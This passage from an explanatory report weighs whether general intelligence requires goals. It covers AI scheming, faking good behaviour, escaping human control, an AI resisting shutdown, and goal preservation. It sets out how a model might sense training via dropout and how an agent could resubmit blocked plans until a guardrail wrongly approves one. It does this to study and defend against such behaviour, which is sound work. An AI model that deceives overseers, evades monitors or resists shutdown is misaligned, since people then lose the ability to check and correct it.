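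He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, a figure he says comes from his gut. It applies to a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and situational awareness, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He is therefore assuming much of what the necessity debate is about. If only 40% of such training runs produced a model with coherent goals and situational awareness, and no other model could scheme, the overall probability would be 10%.

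Removing any one prerequisite would prevent scheming in Carlsmith's sense, but not every kind of deception. A model whose only goal is a high score in the current episode may still fake good behaviour to get it, and if the episode is long, it may even try to escape human control.

### Leaving out people

In 2019 the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argued for more work on systems that don't model humans. They imagine asking an advanced AI to design a city's public transport. The plans look good to inspectors, but a system that has learned what people approve of may have produced plans that only look good. If the system has no model of people, the inspectors' approval is better evidence that the plans are good.

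An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10 of every 100 designs a system produces are good, and inspectors approve all the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. They approve 19 designs, of which 10 are good. If the system has learned to impress inspectors, so that half of its bad designs pass, they approve 55, of which 10 are good. The chance that an approved design is good falls from 53% to 18%.

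Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. Swapping a plus sign and a minus sign in a system that solves puzzles makes it solve them badly, but the same mistake in a system with a detailed model of what people want could make it pursue whatever they most want to avoid.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system that doesn't model people would be less capable. It can't work out what people mean by a vague request, so someone has to specify every task exactly, and people usually forget to specify something they care about. It is also hard to keep information about people out of the system. A transport plan has to include the height of the seats and the times when trains are full, which reveals a good deal about the passengers. Some abilities may also be easiest to build by copying how people think.

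One proposal is to train AI systems in a computer-generated virtual world instead of on human text and video. This would give up the source of most of what today's most general systems have learned. It would also be hard to combine with human feedback, since every correction carries information about the person who made it.

In 2020 Evan Hubinger discussed a related plan to train a system only on mathematics, science and engineering. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does valuable scientific work without modelling anyone. AlphaFold is specialised, however, and even a much broader version couldn't do work that involves dealing with people. Its owners would also have to decide what to do with its discoveries. As Kumar and Garrabrant point out, access to a superhuman theorem prover or a new method of manufacturing doesn't by itself produce a good future.

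All these plans are safe only while the system lacks knowledge about people, which it might gain the first time someone connects it to the internet.

### Shorter goals and less self-knowledge

Developers could also reward a model only for results it can achieve soon. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons, narrower knowledge and fewer available actions as ways to make agents less dangerous. For example, developers could reward a model based on a manager's grade of its work each evening rather than a company's profits over a year.

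The model would then learn to do work that the manager can recognise as good by the evening. It might never propose a product that loses money for six months and then makes a fortune, unless the manager could see its value straight away. This limitation matters less where work is easier to check than to do. A mathematician can often check in an afternoon a proof that she couldn't have found in a year. Carlsmith thinks that much AI safety research may be like this, so people could get models to do it without training them on long-term results.

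Defining a training episode as one day doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore effects beyond that day. Carlsmith cites work by David Krueger and colleagues in which very simple agents learned to act for the benefit of later episodes, even though their training was supposed to make them consider only the current one. Developers have to check which consequences actually affect training.

Developers could also withhold information about a model from the model itself, for example by removing descriptions of AI training and testing from its training data. The model would then be less useful for AI research and might lack information about what its own tools can do. It could also recover much of what was withheld while working. For example, an assistant that reads its user's email will soon come across messages about an AI assistant.

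Even clean text may not be enough. Research from LawZero raises the possibility of a "training awareness" signal that doesn't depend on the data. Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, a technique called dropout, and leave everything on when people use the model. A model that could detect this disturbance in its own activity would have a clue that it was in training. Withholding information therefore seems more useful for delaying situational awareness than for preventing it, though a delay would give developers time to look for unwanted goals.

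### A predictor that checks an agent

With a guardrail, the agent can keep its goals, and only the system that checks it must have none. Bengio and colleagues would check an agent's actions in the same way as the predictor's own answers. The scaffold blocks any action that raises the log-odds of a particular harm by more than a set limit.

Suppose the chance of a serious accident at a factory is 1 in 10,000 if an agent does nothing and 1 in 1,000 if it changes a setting. Changing the setting raises the odds about tenfold, which adds 2.3 to their natural logarithm. The guardrail blocks the change if its limit is 1, because that limit only lets the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7.

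The same limit allows much larger increases in risk when an accident is already likely. An action that raises the chance of an accident from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by only 2.3, so the guardrail allows it, even though it adds far more risk than the change the guardrail blocked. Developers would need a stricter limit for such cases.

A guardrail also takes up people's time and blocks some useful work. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, people have to review about 100 false alarms a day. Occasional wrong approvals become serious if the agent can revise a blocked plan and resubmit it. If a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of approving at least one in 100 attempts. Stopping the agent after the first serious block would limit these retries, but false alarms would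 then interrupt more useful work.

The largest cost may be the predictor. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so guarding a leading agent this way means paying for a second system of similar ability.

If general intelligence requires goals, a guardrail model as capable as the agent it checks will have goals of its own, and someone will have to check the guardrail too. Designers would then have to rely on narrower checkers, which might work for some harms because recognising a dangerous plan is often easier than inventing one. If goals can be confined to the scaffold around the model, a guardrail without goals is possible, and it could make agents safer even if they win every commercial competition.

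### Today's systems and their missing ingredients

Someone who believes that general intelligence requires goals and a self-model might find this reassuring, because if today's systems lack either one, perhaps they aren't dangerous yet.

A system can do harm without general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues point to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, which can encourage harmful beliefs or plans in vulnerable people. A chatbot can do this without any goal that outlasts the conversation. No one has shown that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had lasting goals of their own, either. Current models also have partial forms of many of the properties this report examines, including enough situational awareness to recognise some tests.

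The claim that general intelligence requires goals is reassuring only in the short term. If it is true, any general intelligence that developers build will have goals, even if current systems have none. People who think goals are optional have better grounds for long-term optimism, because they can hope to build very capable systems that never acquire any.

### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

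Müller and Cannon offer a different kind of reassurance. They think the standard argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so that in principle even a superintelligence could want only to make paperclips.

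Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to look beyond its immediate task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning. But the orthogonality thesis, they argue, is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

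Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. The line between these thoughts looks arbitrary to them.

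Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips to explain why an AI that can question its goal may still keep it. Suppose the AI considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. At that moment, it still judges what is "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it decides not to switch.

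An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might change that goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to smash the paperclip-maker unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip-maker accepts because that gets it the most paperclips. Bostrom describes a gentler case, in which an agent makes keeping its word a final goal so that others will trust it enough to do business. In both cases the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goal it already has.

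Häggström grants that the Go program could understand ethics. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or cause great suffering, but it would need a further reason to care. He argues that Müller and Cannon are right only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his own reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal.

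Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe. Häggström mentions Bostrom's example of a world where it is objectively right to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent AI that discovered this might turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals and change them. But people have many goals and can judge one by another. A father who gives up gambling for his children's sake is still relying on a goal he already had, his children's welfare. An AI with several goals could reconsider some of them in the same way, and this might make it safer if concern for people were among them. That safety would come from the goals it started with rather than from its intelligence.

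If general intelligence includes skill at ethical reasoning, as Müller and Cannon suppose, then by definition it requires the ability to think about goals. A predictor could have this ability without having any goals of its own, since it could estimate how a philosopher would assess a plan without itself wanting to carry out the plan or prevent it. Müller and Cannon also concede that a system with only instrumental intelligence could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Their argument is therefore mostly about what to call such a system and gives little reason to worry less about it.

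### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version of the thesis. He excludes goals that are too complicated for the agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. For any other goal, he considers what would follow if the thesis were false. If no highly capable system could have the goal of counting grains of sand, then a wealthy society that badly wanted to count sand would have to fail even with a million years to prepare, which is very hard to believe.

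Bostrom's thesis is only about skill at planning for a goal, so he argues that it can hold even if a goal like counting sand is irrational. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never minds the prospect of pain as long as it will happen on a Tuesday. The man's attitude may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning his week around it.

The orthogonality thesis is only that such agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who defend this modest claim and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. This is a fair criticism of some uses of the thesis, although Bostrom explicitly limits it to what is logically possible. Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly useful to designers as a warning that intelligence alone won't give a system good goals.

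Armstrong's argument also starts from agents that have goals, so it can't show that every intelligent system must have them. How developers build and train a system largely determines how likely it is to have goals and what those goals are.

### What developers are building

The leading companies are mostly building agents, which they design to act autonomously, mainly in pursuit of goals that users give them. LawZero therefore goes too far in its funding announcement of September 2026 when it describes the most advanced current systems as "designed to act autonomously and pursue their own goals". Whether training also gives agents goals of their own is still disputed.

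LawZero runs the best-known attempt to build a general system without goals. It started in June 2025 with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. Its backers included the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and Schmidt Sciences, a research funder founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. LawZero released its mathematical safety argument in July 2026. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test parts of Scientist AI.

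Much larger sums followed in September. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, a slightly larger amount. According to BetaKit, LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

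LawZero hopes to use Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail for other developers' models. When it started, Bengio told reporters that its first aim was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train a version as large as the leading models.
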